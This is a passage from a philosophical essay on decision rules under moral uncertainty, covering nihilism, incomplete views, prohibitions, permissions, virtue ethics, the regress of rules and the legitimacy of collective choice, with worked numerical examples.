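Nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad and nothing is right or wrong, is the most incomplete view. By contrast, a *uniform* view, on which all options are equally good, adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects the choice, even at a credence of 99.9%. Nihilism has no amounts to add, so giving it any credence leaves every option's total undefined. MacAskill calls this consequence "pretty terrifying", because intelligent philosophers defend nihilism and it is hard to justify giving it no credence.

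Jacob Ross argued that we can ignore nihilism. If some views we give credence to favour A over B, and none favours B over A, then A is the rational choice. Nihilism favours neither option, so it can't count against A.

MacAskill objects that this principle can lead in a circle. He imagines the leader of a world government who is choosing between three policies:

- Policy A controls population and uses some scarce resources. A billion people live at a well-being of 4 and a billion at 2, with moderate damage to the environment.
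- Policy B controls population and preserves resources. Two billion people live at 2, with no damage.
- Policy C preserves resources without controlling population. Five billion people live at 2 and five billion at 1.

The leader has credence in three incomplete views. The first compares only populations of the same size, by their average well-being, so it ranks A above B and leaves C unranked. The second values average well-being and the environment but gives no way to weigh one against the other. It ranks B above C, because B has the higher average and both preserve the environment, and it leaves A unranked. The third values total well-being and equality, also with no way to weigh them. It ranks C above A, because C does better on both, and it leaves B unranked. By Ross's principle, the leader should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

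In correspondence, Ross suggested a narrower principle. An option is rational if some views give us most reason to choose it and no view gives us any reason against it. This separates nihilism, on which there are no reasons, from views on which reasons conflict. In MacAskill's example, the leader no longer has to choose A over B, because the environmentalist view gives her a reason against A. MacAskill argues that the revision fails too. A circle returns if each view gives no reasons concerning the third policy, rather than conflicting ones.

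Filling in the gaps and rescaling stops a tiny credence in nihilism from making every choice undefined, but it doesn't give Ross what he wanted either. If someone has 60% credence in nihilism and 40% in views that all favour saving a life, some ways of filling in nihilism outweigh those views, and the rule gives no recommendation. We could avoid that by treating nihilism as a uniform view. I think this is sensible in practice, since nihilism gives no one grounds to object, but it still replaces nihilism with a different view.

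### Why no rule fits every view

Tarsney treats ordinal and incomplete views as only part of a wider problem, which he calls structural diversity. A view might allow infinite values, measure options along several dimensions, or just sort them into permissible and impermissible. Common-sense morality probably mixes several structures. For example, its comparisons can be precise when the same medicine goes to more people but vague when they involve beauty. One could avoid the problem by declaring it irrational to have credence in any view that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory. Tarsney thinks the long debate over those axioms counts against this. Doing so would also exclude many views from the assembly before it had considered them.

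The moral parliament and bargaining also need more than a ranking. Delegates for the total view accepted a deal because it raised their expected score from 42 to 46. Stewardship ranks the three futures, but its ranking doesn't determine whether an 80% chance of Cluster and a 20% chance of Garden is better than a 60% chance of Garden and a 40% chance of Expansion, so its delegates wouldn't know whether to accept the same deal. Nash bargaining multiplies the sizes of the views' gains, which an ordinal view doesn't define.

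Tarsney considers three ways of combining views with different structures. The first, *enrichment*, adds structure to the sparser views, as the Borda rule does. Besides the objections above, he doubts that anyone could extend enrichment to every possible structure without a collection of ad hoc devices.

Under *depletion*, we keep only the information that all the views share, such as their rankings. This respects ordinal views but discards magnitudes. In Tarsney's example, Alice has a credence of 0.49 in a view on which only pleasure matters, 0.49 in one on which beauty matters too, and 0.02 in an ordinal view. Option A is better by 1 unit on the pleasure-only view, while option B is better by 100 of the same units on the view that includes beauty. The ordinal view also ranks A above B. If we ignore the magnitudes, A wins by 0.51 to 0.49, despite the much larger difference in B's favour.

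Tarsney tentatively defends *multi-stage aggregation* as the least bad approach. In his two-stage version, we first group the views that call for the same rule and combine each group by that rule. We then combine the results with the remaining views, using only the structure that all views share. He wants a rule to use all the available relevant information without inventing any.

This method avoids assigning steps of equal size to stewardship, but it can give the view less influence. Suppose the assembly's credences are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the total and average views share a unit. MEC combines those two views into a ranking of Expansion (48), Cluster (44) and Garden (32), with a joint credence of 0.8. Stewardship's 0.2 can't overturn that ranking, so Expansion wins, whereas the one-step method selected Cluster. The average view's 0.3 now supports a ranking that puts its own favourite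 last. If all three views had voted separately for their favourites, Garden and Expansion would have tied at 0.5. Tarsney could answer that the average view was counted in the first stage, but stewardship wasn't, and it is outweighed by the combined credence of two views that disagree with each other.

The two-stage method also violates Updating Consistency, for the reason that led MacAskill and colleagues to reject working in stages. Tarsney replies that their one-step method violates it too:

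| View | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two views share a unit, so we rescale them together. Z's enormous negative score raises their joint variance so much that, after rescaling, their preference for X over Y nearly vanishes, and Y wins. If the decision-maker stops believing the first view, this effect disappears and X wins. Her credence in the first view therefore makes X lose, even though that view ranks X highest. Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible method satisfies Updating Consistency. If he is right, every plausible method will sometimes penalize a view because the decision-maker has credence in it, which is hard to reconcile with giving views equal say.

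He raises a similar problem for cases where people are also uncertain about the facts. MacAskill and colleagues respond by averaging over moral and factual possibilities together, instead of first working out what each view recommends given the uncertain facts. This method leaves out part of any view that includes its own attitude to risk. For example, if a view says we should be especially cautious when humanity's survival is uncertain, the method keeps the view's ranking of outcomes but replaces its caution with an ordinary average. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by treating attitudes to uncertainty as part of rationality, not morality, and they don't think a rule for moral uncertainty has to accommodate mistakes about rationality. Someone who favors caution on moral grounds would dispute that classification.

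## What happens to views built on prohibitions, permissions or character?

Much of ordinary morality consists of prohibitions, permissions, claims people have on each other, and ideas about what sort of person to be. None of these starts from a ranking of futures, and MEC can use them only after someone has turned them into scores.

The usual way to handle these views is to *consequentialize* them, which means restating each one as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. For example, a ban on killing becomes the claim that every outcome in which the agent has killed an innocent person is worse than every outcome in which she has merely let people die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the scores given to outcomes only have to match the view's verdicts, not its reasons. A Kantian can therefore object if the scores give the wrong verdicts, but not merely because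 she doesn't think in scores.

### Prohibitions

Suppose Expansion requires a thousand rocket launches, each with an independent 1% chance of killing a bystander. One of the assembly's views is absolutist and prohibits killing an innocent person, even as a side effect, whatever the benefits. The assembly has to decide what number to enter for a killing.

A score of minus infinity seems to fit breaking an absolute prohibition, since no finite benefit can make up for it, but it also makes a single launch score as badly as a deliberate massacre, because a 1% chance of minus infinity is still minus infinity. This holds even if the assembly's credence in the absolutist view is one in a million. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this danger "Pascalian paralysis".

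A *lexical* scale avoids infinities by giving each option two scores. The first is −1 if the option breaks the prohibition and 0 if it doesn't. The second covers everything else and matters only when the first scores tie. This works well when outcomes are certain. Under risk, the assembly has to minimize the chance of a killing before considering anything else, so it must choose a future where that chance is one in a billion lower, even if everyone in that future is miserable.

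A finite number has the opposite problem of making the prohibition too weak. If a killing counts as −1,000 and a life saved as 1, a view meant to forbid all killing permits killing one person to save 1,001.

A better repair caps the benefits. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while a killing still counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies a killing that is certain to happen, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable, so a single launch might go ahead. An absolutist who is sure of her view could probably accept this. The repair doesn't work for the assembly, because the total view has no cap. With equal credence in the two views and a common unit, MEC permits a killing that is certain to happen once the gain on the total view exceeds about 1,000. When other views count too, a prohibition either overrides them all or can be outweighed by a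 large enough gain.

The assembly could instead keep the prohibition out of the calculation. Under a *threshold rule*, it rules out every option whose chance of breaking the prohibition is too high, say above 10%, and applies MEC to the rest. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) gives the best-known objection. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. You ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, but you must never shoot an innocent one, who doesn't know what he is doing, and you can't tell which kind either skier is. If each has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, the rule permits shooting either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 15.4%.

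The launches have the same problem. A programme of ten launches has a 9.6% chance of killing someone and passes, but a programme of eleven has a 10.5% chance and fails, although the eleventh launch is no riskier than the others. Aboodi and two co-authors suggest applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. All thousand launches then pass if they endanger different people, even though there is a 99.996% chance that at least one person will die.

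It is also unclear why the threshold should be 10% and not 9%. Tarsney derives a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option is hard to justify, whatever one's attitude to risk.

In his example, he has tickets for a big game, but he may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss.

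| Chance that he promised | Option | Chance of 5 or better | Chance of 20 or better | Chance of keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Paint | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Game | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 49% | Paint | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 49% | Game | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50%, painting does at least as well in every column, so he ought to paint. At 49%, the game has a better chance of reaching 20, so dominance no longer rules it out. The threshold falls to 40% in a version where he might not enjoy the game.

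Tarsney admits that a 50% threshold seems far too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person. Deontologists can add stricter principles, but if the acceptable risk depends on how serious the wrong is, they come close to weighing wrongs against benefits. He thinks that gives up most of what makes their view distinctive.

For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately. The assembly could then approve a thousand launches one at a time, but the same prohibition would rule them out if they came only as a package. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive, but he thinks every alternative is worse for an absolutist. He sets out a series of small steps that starts with taking a 1% risk of killing one person to save ten and ends with killing ten people for certain to save ten thousand. He thinks the least bad place to stop is where many separate choices become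 a single choice.

Dominance also makes the absolutist's influence depend sharply on credence. Suppose launching is certain to kill someone and all the other views clearly favour it. Staying at home dominates if the credence in the absolutist view is 0.5, but not if it is 0.49, in which case the prohibition has no effect unless the assembly adds another principle. An absolutist could use this rule for her own doubts about the facts, but she has less reason to accept it as a way of sharing decisions with people who reject the prohibition.

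### Permissions

Many people think morality allows them to do less than the best. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd argue that MEC leaves almost no room for this. They imagine a runaway trolley heading towards five strangers, which you can stop only by letting it crush your legs. The sacrifice is admirable but optional according to common-sense morality, while a more demanding view requires it.

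Applying MEC requires comparing the two options on the common-sense view. If the sacrifice is more choiceworthy or the two are equal, any credence in the demanding view makes the sacrifice the only appropriate choice. If the sacrifice is less choiceworthy, because you have strong reasons to protect your own body, MEC could favor either option. Even if you are almost certain that morality gives you a choice, MEC gives you one only if the expected scores tie. The same problem would arise for a generation that could give up most of its comforts for its distant descendants. Unless the scores tied exactly, MEC would either require the sacrifice or forbid it.

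Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose giving each option two numbers. Its *requiring strength* is how strongly the reasons for it count towards making it obligatory, and its *justifying strength* is how strongly they count towards making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. For example, your right over your own body can justify keeping your legs without requiring you to keep them.

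Under their rule, called Expected Balance of Reasons, the decision-maker averages each kind of strength across the views and applies the same test to the averages. Suppose you have equal credence in the two views, and rescuing five people has a strength of 5 on both. Refusing has a justifying strength of 0.5 on the demanding view and 10 on the common-sense view, so the common-sense view would require you to sacrifice your legs only if more than about ten people were in danger.

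| People in danger | Justifying strength of refusing on the common-sense view | Average justifying strength of refusing | Requiring strength of rescuing | May you refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.25 | 5 | yes |
| 8 | 10 | 5.25 | 8 | no |
| 8 | 100 | 50.25 | 8 | yes |

The permission is weaker than it would be if you were certain of common-sense morality, but it doesn't disappear. The rule gives the same answers as MEC when requiring and justifying strengths never differ. It also blocks Tarsney's argument about someone choosing between a $500 television and a donation to charity. Tarsney thinks that if she is sure giving is either obligatory or optional but admirable, she ought to give, because giving is at least as good on both views and may be better. Kaczmarek and Lloyd answer that a single scale of "better" leaves out what might justify buying the television.

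The rule can also permit too much, because a very improbable view can excuse an option that the assembly has strong reasons to avoid. On a theory developed by Teruji Thomas, the prospect of a miserable life gives people a reason that requires them to prevent it, while the prospect of happy lives only justifies creating them. Suppose a plan would create a great many happy people and one person whose life isn't worth living. Its requiring strength is −100 on every view, compared with 10 for the alternative. The assembly has a credence of 0.999 that creating happy people justifies nothing, and 0.001 in a view on which it gives the plan a justifying strength of 100,000. The average justifying strength, weighted by credence, is 100, so the rule permits the plan.

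Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that this result may be due to the unusual credences, and that avoiding it could create worse problems elsewhere. They add that the plan still counts as much worse than the alternative, even though both are permissible. But if the assembly decides by that judgement, it is again choosing the option with the greatest requiring strength.

People who believe in such permissions could accept this translation more easily than MEC's, because it separates what justifies an act from what requires it. It still needs common units across views for both justifying and requiring strength. It may also give the assembly little freedom in practice, because someone who refuses to lose her legs is protecting her own body, while an assembly that chooses Garden or Expansion mostly decides what happens to other people.

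### Verdicts that depend on the alternatives

On some person-affecting views, people have a complaint about a future if they could have been better off in another available one, while people who never exist have no complaints. On these views, the best future is the one with the smallest total complaint. Suppose the assembly can stay on Earth, found a settlement cheaply, or found one at great cost. The settlers would be the same people in both settlements, and there would be as many of them as there are people alive now.

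| Future | Well-being of people now | Well-being of settlers | Total view | Complaint score without the costly settlement | Complaint score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | none exist | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap settlement | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0 | −4 |
| Costly settlement | 7 | 8 | 15 | not available | −3 |

Nobody has a complaint about the cheap settlement unless the costly one is possible, in which case the settlers can complain that they could have had 8 instead of 4. With a credence of 0.3 in the total view, 0.7 in the person-affecting view and a common unit, MEC favours the cheap settlement over staying by 4.2 to 3 when the costly one is unavailable. When all three futures are available, MEC favours staying, which scores 3, against 2.4 for the costly settlement and 1.4 for the cheap one.

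Adding a doomsday option caused a similar problem for variance voting, but through rescaling. Here the exchange rate is fixed, and the person-affecting view's own verdict changes. The view violates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls expansion consistency, which requires that if two options are both permissible on a short list, then adding more options leaves either both permissible or neither. The assembly therefore has no fixed score to enter for the cheap settlement.

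The best repair is to include the alternatives in the option's description. "A cheap settlement when a better one was possible" scores −4, and "a cheap settlement when nothing better was possible" scores 0. Supporters of the view could accept this, because they think the two acts are morally different. But the assembly never has to choose between them, since in any one decision the costly settlement is either possible or not. That makes it harder to say what determines the size of the gap between the two scores. Any rescaling over all possible options also becomes much more complicated, because with ten futures, each one appears on 512 different lists of options.

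A member who wants to stay on Earth could try to get her way by adding the costly settlement to the agenda. A defender of the view can answer that only the options people could really carry out matter, whether or not they are on the agenda. But then the assembly has to know which settlements will be feasible before it can score any of them.

Contractualism raises a further difficulty. It holds that the right principles are those no individual could reasonably reject, and whether an objection is reasonable depends partly on how much the alternatives would burden other people. Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge objections to a risk before or after its outcome is known. A technology might benefit ten billion people slightly but give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by it. Everyone might reasonably accept that beforehand, just as people cycle to the shops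 to save half an hour even though walking is slightly safer. Afterwards, about 10,000 people would have died so that others could benefit slightly.

*Ex ante* contractualists judge the technology by each person's prospects beforehand, and *ex post* contractualists judge it by what actually happens to each person. If the assembly scores outcomes first and averages them afterwards, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend, it in effect adopts the *ex post* version. An *ex ante* contractualist could accept the translation only if the assembly scored each person's whole prospect. Some deontologists have a related objection, because they think a reckless act that happens to harm nobody is still worse than an act that carried no risk of harm. For them, an outcome's score depends on what else might have happened.

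### Character and judgement

Virtue ethicists judge actions by the character traits they express, such as courage, justice or greed. Virtue ethics was the most popular of the three theories in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, so an assembly that left it out would ignore many people. But a virtue ethicist may have no general answer to whether Expansion is better than Garden. People might settle other worlds out of curiosity and generosity, or because they can't bear limits, and the settlements could look much the same.

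A description of an outcome can include people's motives, so the assembly could divide Expansion into a generous version and an arrogant one. But it can't choose between them, because it doesn't control the motives of people born centuries later. It could only estimate how likely each version is. The calculation would then treat virtue ethics as a preference for futures that contain more virtue. Supporters of virtue ethics might agree with that preference, but they wouldn't recognize it as their theory, because they mainly wanted to know how a virtuous assembly would act now.

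Particularists deny that general principles determine what is right, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. A particularist could study Garden, Cluster and Expansion closely and rank them, but she couldn't score every possible option in advance, as broad normalization requires. She is also uncertain about particular verdicts rather than theories. For example, she may be 60% confident that Garden is permissible and 30% confident that Expansion is.

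My Favourite Option can use those figures directly. But van de Poel (2025) observes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that sorting options into permissible and impermissible is less natural for utilitarians. Someone has to decide whether their view permits only the best option or also options that are nearly as good. A rule that suits particularists therefore requires an arbitrary decision about a rival view.

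Van de Poel's main objection to MEC, which many virtue ethicists and particularists would share, is that a government using it can't give citizens a moral reason that explains why its decision is right. He imagines a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during a pandemic. It has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a social justice view and 0.2 in a libertarian view. With his invented scores, the full lockdown wins with 31 points, against 26 for each of the others. If the government uses only the rankings behind those scores, and scores each option by its place in the rankings, the partial lockdown wins. In either case, the government can tell citizens only how the calculation came out.

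A defender of MEC could compare it to elections, which are also justified by their procedure. Van de Poel replies that MEC lacks their democratic legitimacy, since it assumes a single decision-maker with credences. He suggests dropping the assumption that each theory must first rank the options by itself. People would instead deliberate until their principles, judgements about cases and moral doubts fit together. Virtue ethicists and particularists could take part without inventing scores. But this loses much of what made a formal rule attractive as a fallback, because people who start with the same disagreement could deliberate carefully and still reach different decisions.

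The planning method in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* ranks theories instead of assigning them credences. Each theory can use its own kind of information, such as numbers for utilitarianism and duties kept or broken for deontology. For each possible outcome, the planner checks in hindsight whether another action would have been less likely to violate a theory. It then tries to minimize the chance of this kind of regret.

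The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. With each death counted as −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. If utilitarianism ranks above a duty not to steal, Hal should steal. If the duty ranks higher, he should wait, even if stealing would save a hundred people.

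An absolutist could accept this method if her theory ranked first. Supporters of lower-ranked theories have little reason to accept it, because the ranking matters far more than any difference in stakes. The method also assumes that moral information adds up from one step of a plan to the next. This assumption is natural when counting deaths, but a virtue ethicist may doubt that a person's character is a sum of separate acts.

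### Refusing to weigh

Suppose a member of the assembly accepts the total view but agrees with Weatherson, Harman and Hedden that confidence in moral views doesn't affect what people ought to do. The assembly can include the total view in its table, but her belief about moral confidence provides no scores for futures and is a reason not to use the table at all. A religious member might similarly think that putting a probability on God's commands is itself a failure of faith.

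The assembly could try to persuade them. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, challenges the claim that moral and factual uncertainty should affect our actions differently. She uses cases like the doctor and the safer drug, and argues that the apparent differences between the two can be explained away. Hedden agrees with Harman that moral ignorance may be no excuse, because moral facts are accessible in principle. Van de Poel replies that they may still be inaccessible in practice, and that it is unclear what more a person could do to avoid blame once she has tried as hard as she can to resolve her doubts.

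These are good reasons to take moral uncertainty seriously, but they don't provide a translation. A lexical scale wouldn't help, because the objection is to weighing moral claims by their probability on any scale. The assembly could treat the member's refusal as a constraint and leave her view out of the calculation. The others would then choose a future without giving it any weight.

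## Can a method be chosen without already taking sides?

An assembly that can't agree on an exchange rate between the total and average views might prefer a rule that doesn't need one, such as My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option or the Borda rule. But all three can cause a loss when opinion is shifting, which is the objection that led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory.

### The price of avoiding comparisons

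In that case, the assembly has equal credence in the two views, and a new argument will soon raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but nobody knows which. The members will then choose between a bold option, which scores 5 on the view that is ahead and 1 on the other, and a safe option, which scores 4 on both.

If the total view is true, the argument probably supports it. The argument has a 50% chance of supporting the total view, and if it does, the view has a 60% chance of being true, so the chance of both is 30%. Dividing this by the 50% chance that the total view is true gives 60%. The members can therefore calculate what each plan is worth on each view before they read anything. The exchange rate in the last column is the number of total-view units that one average-view unit is worth.

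| Plan | Total view | Average view | Exchange rates at which MEC selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bold option | 3.4 | 3.4 | none |
| Take it only if the total view is ahead | 4.6 | 2.8 | below 0.5 |
| Take it only if the average view is ahead | 2.8 | 4.6 | above 2 |
| Never take it | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 to 2 |

My Favourite Theory leads to the first plan, which is worse than the last on both views. This requires no exchange rate, since we compare numbers only within a column. Gustafsson thinks an adequate rule would never lead someone to follow a plan when another available plan has a higher expected value on every view they take seriously.

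Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which the options don't depend on which view the argument supports, since that dependence may seem odd. A coin toss determines whether the bold option is worth 7 on the total view and 1 on the average view, or the reverse, while the safe option is worth 6 on both. My Favourite Theory now selects the bold option only when it is worth 7 on the view with the higher credence. Whichever view is true, this gives a 30% chance of 7, a 20% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 6, for an expected value of 5.3. Always choosing the safe option would again have been better, and this remains so unless the argument raises the leading view's credence above five-sixths.

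Other rules have the same defect. With only two options, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, equal ranges and narrow variance voting all pick the option that is better on the view with more credence. A moral parliament that met after the argument came out would too, because its 60 delegates on one side and 40 on the other would have nothing to trade. Even a real lottery weighted by credence would be worth only 3.64 on each view in the original case.

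Gustafsson thinks the problem is general. Without comparisons between views, the assembly can only go on the fact that two views conflict and one has slightly more credence. It is hard to see what it could do except follow the view with more credence.

### Planning ahead

The assembly could choose a plan before reading the argument and stick to it. Neither view ranks "always take the bold option" first, so My Favourite Theory would no longer select it. But neither view ranks the safe plan first either, so My Favourite Theory would still have to break a tie between a plan that favours the total view and one that favours the average view. Sticking to the plan would also mean ignoring the new moral evidence, and Gustafsson sees no reason why plans made at one moment should have special authority later. A constitution might give later members a legal reason to follow the plan, but it wouldn't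 make the old credences more accurate.

Another reply is to apply the rule to whole plans. If we score the four plans by the Borda rule, never taking the bold option gets 4 points, the two plans that favour one view get 3 each, and always taking the bold option gets 2. The winning plan avoids the loss. However, what the assembly should do once the total view is ahead then depends partly on options it would have had if the average view were ahead. Gustafsson finds it implausible that options that are no longer available should matter. An assembly planning for centuries also couldn't list all its possible plans.

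Scoring every possible option doesn't help either. Most options would have infinitely many others ranked above and below them, so their Borda scores would be undefined. The total view has no best possible option, so it has no range from worst to best to equalize. Variance voting can use the credences the decision-maker had before she had any evidence, but Gustafsson doubts that what she should do now depends on what she believed then.

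MEC avoids the loss at every exchange rate, provided the rate stays the same. Gustafsson therefore thinks MEC might still be the best approach, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. (He also leaves open that it may be irrational to be uncertain between moral views at all, which he admits is little help to someone who is.)

This is a good reason to fix some exchange rate, but it doesn't make any particular rate neutral. In the example, a rate below 0.5 favors the total view over the average view, and a rate above 2 does the reverse. Rates in between lead to the safe plan here, but different payoffs would move the boundaries. The rate must also stay the same when opinion changes. If whichever side was ahead could set it, the total view's supporters might choose 0.4 and the average view's supporters 2.5, and the assembly would still always take the bold option.

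### Doubts about the rule itself

People can be uncertain about methods as well as moral views. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* counts this among the most serious worries about the whole approach. If the members are unsure whether to follow MEC or a more cautious rule, they seem to need another rule to decide, and they may be unsure about that one too.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it. Suppose instead that a rule applies to a person only if she accepts it, so that when she doubts it she needs a higher rule that takes account of her doubt. A reasonable person should have some doubt about the rules at every level, so on this view she could never rationally do anything, even with unlimited time to think, which Tarsney considers absurd.

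The regress would be harmless if the levels eventually agreed. Tarsney discusses a proof by the economist Philip Trammell that they do under certain conditions:

- At each level, the person has credence in only finitely many rules.
- Every rule gives every option a score, and all the scores are on one scale.
- Every rule is "compromising". If an option has different scores at the level below, its new score lies strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

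Each level then narrows the range of scores until only one remains. That score is a *fixed point*, because applying the rules again would not change it. The process may have to continue beyond every finite level unless the person meets further conditions.

We can try this with Garden, which scores 90 on the average view (credence 0.6) and 10 on the total view (credence 0.4). Suppose the members have equal credence in MEC and in a cautious rule that takes the midpoint between an option's average score and its lowest score, and that they use these two rules with the same credences at every level.

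| What the members are unsure about | Garden under MEC | Garden under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moral views | 58 | 34 |
| Rules | 46 | 40 |
| Rules for choosing between rules | 43 | 41.5 |
| Limit | 42 | 42 |

Cluster scores 55 on both views, so it scores 55 at every level and wins. The members can choose a future without becoming certain of a rule.

But the process favours caution, because the cautious rule lowers Garden's score again at each level. If the cautious rule has a credence of only 0.1, averaging the two rules' scores once gives Garden 55.6, which beats Cluster. At the fixed point, Garden scores 53.6 and loses. So whether to stop after one round or continue is another choice that affects which future wins.

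Many rules don't meet the conditions. Tarsney points out that My Favourite Theory isn't compromising and that My Favourite Option doesn't appear to give scores on a scale. Maximin isn't compromising either, because it always returns the lowest score. If the members have 99% credence in MEC and 1% in maximin at every level, Garden's score starts at 58 under MEC, falls below Cluster's 55 after seven more rounds and approaches 10 in the limit. A rule with only 1% credence would then decide the choice, much as a view with tiny credence can under MEC. If the members also have some credence in maximax, which always returns the highest score, the scores still range from 10 to 90 after any number of rounds.

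The requirement of a common scale is even harder to meet. The members would have to compare points under MEC with places in a Borda ranking, so the problem of comparing moral views would recur as a problem of comparing rules. Tarsney accepts that the proof is important but doesn't think it solves the regress in general.

### Stopping somewhere

Sepielli suggests that people can act on a rule while they aren't consciously doubting it. For example, he can play a guitar chord without hesitating, even though he wouldn't bet his life on the names of the strings. As Tarsney reports, Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act but not why acting on an uncertain rule isn't reckless. He still thinks a leap of faith about a higher-level rule is better than one about an ordinary moral rule. An assembly that has spent years debating its rules can hardly say that it isn't consciously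 doubting them.

Tarsney lists several other ways out, none of which he finds promising. One could let people act on a rule when their doubts about it are small enough, hold that rationality requires certainty about its own rules, or accept that nobody who is uncertain about them can be fully rational. One could also deny that there is a single answer to what a person rationally ought to do. There would be one answer given her doubts about morality, another given her doubts about rules, and so on, with nothing to settle conflicts between them. That would not help an assembly whose members disagree about which answer to act on.

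His own solution is to stop at the rule for moral uncertainty. He holds that being rational means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about what one has reason to do, and that beliefs about rationality itself needn't affect the choice. He uses MEC as an example of a rule that captures this idea, though he leans towards one based on stochastic dominance. If MEC is correct, it applies even to someone who is convinced that she should follow My Favourite Theory.

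Tarsney argues that any general account of rationality will apply to some people who reject it, because otherwise nobody could be wrong about what it is rational to do, and it would be unclear what beliefs about rationality were about. This is a good defence of having some rule that applies whether or not everyone accepts it. But it doesn't identify the rule, and the assembly would have to tell a member who prefers a moral parliament that she is mistaken. The assembly can therefore end the regress this way only by taking a side in the dispute about methods.

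### Is the search misconceived?

Harman and Weatherson would reject the search for a rule much earlier. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman considers a person who is 90% sure that an act is required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and 10% sure that doing it would be deeply wrong. Harman argues that if the act is in fact required, the person should do it whatever her doubts, even though the risk seems too great. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) similarly argues that moral recklessness isn't a wrong.

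Sepielli has replied to both. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* (2016), he argues that the quality of a person's motives doesn't determine whether moral probabilities matter to what she should do, so Weatherson's complaint about fetishism doesn't show that they are irrelevant. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, he answers Harman's worry about excusing wrongdoing by replacing the person's own confidence with the probability her evidence supports. Someone raised to think cruelty harmless may be certain of it even though her evidence makes it improbable.

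Tarsney considers a case by Abelard Podgorski almost decisive against Harman and Weatherson's view that only the true moral theory matters. You have equal credence in two moral theories and can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. On each theory, one outcome is worth 1 and the other −2, but the theories disagree about which is which. The gamble's expected value is therefore −0.5 on either theory, so on Harman and Weatherson's view you should refuse it. But suppose you know that the gamble will produce whichever outcome is good on the true theory. It is then certain to be worth 1, and refusing it would be a mistake.

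The case relies on an unusual link between moral truth and ordinary facts, and Tarsney notes that not everyone accepts his conclusion. But it shows that someone who ignores moral probabilities can end up rejecting an option they know is better.

Even if Harman and Weatherson are right, their position can't replace the fallback, because they think the assembly should choose the future that is best on the true moral view, and each side already believes its own view is true. They could fairly answer that they are describing what people ought to do, not offering a way to settle disputes. Their position does help a member who rejects the assembly's calculation, because on their account the result gives her no reason to change her mind.

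### Rational, fair or legitimate

A defender of MEC can concede much of the criticism in earlier sections and reply that the rule was meant to be rational, not fair. Its purpose is to guide how one person responds to her own beliefs, and she doesn't have to give her moral views equal influence, any more than a doctor has to give rival diagnoses equal weight.

This is a good defence of MEC as advice to an individual, but making it means giving up the claim that MEC could settle disagreement between people. Suppose three members agree on the credences in the case of the new argument but use exchange rates of 0.4, 1 and 2.5. All three follow MEC perfectly, and each arrives at a different plan. None has made a reasoning error that the others could point out, so the assembly still has to decide whose plan to follow.

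A public decision also needs *legitimacy*, meaning that those who make it have the right to impose it on others. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without consent. Likewise, a small committee could correctly calculate the best future and still have no right to impose it on everyone else.

Steingrüber and Baum, who discuss this problem for AI systems, leave open whether MEC could justify coercing people or whether its justification is "of the wrong kind". There is good reason to think it is the wrong kind for the assembly, because a member who must live in Garden can accept the arithmetic and still ask who authorized the credences and the exchange rate.

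The demand for legitimacy isn't neutral either, because it assumes that coercion needs a justification, which is a moral claim. Steingrüber and Baum notice this and suggest that people may be more certain of this claim than of most others. They also warn that what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a decision. For example, people who disagree about Garden and Expansion might agree only that nobody should destroy the Earth.

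The assembly could instead vote on which method to use, but its members can often predict which future each method would select. When the total view has a credence of 0.4, MEC selects Garden and the moral parliament selects Cluster, so a supporter of the total view would vote for the parliament. At 0.6, MEC selects Expansion and the parliament still selects Cluster, so she would vote for MEC. Holding the vote before anyone knows the credences would make such strategic voting harder but wouldn't prevent it entirely, because someone who thinks her view has enormous stakes already has a reason to prefer a method that takes stakes into account.
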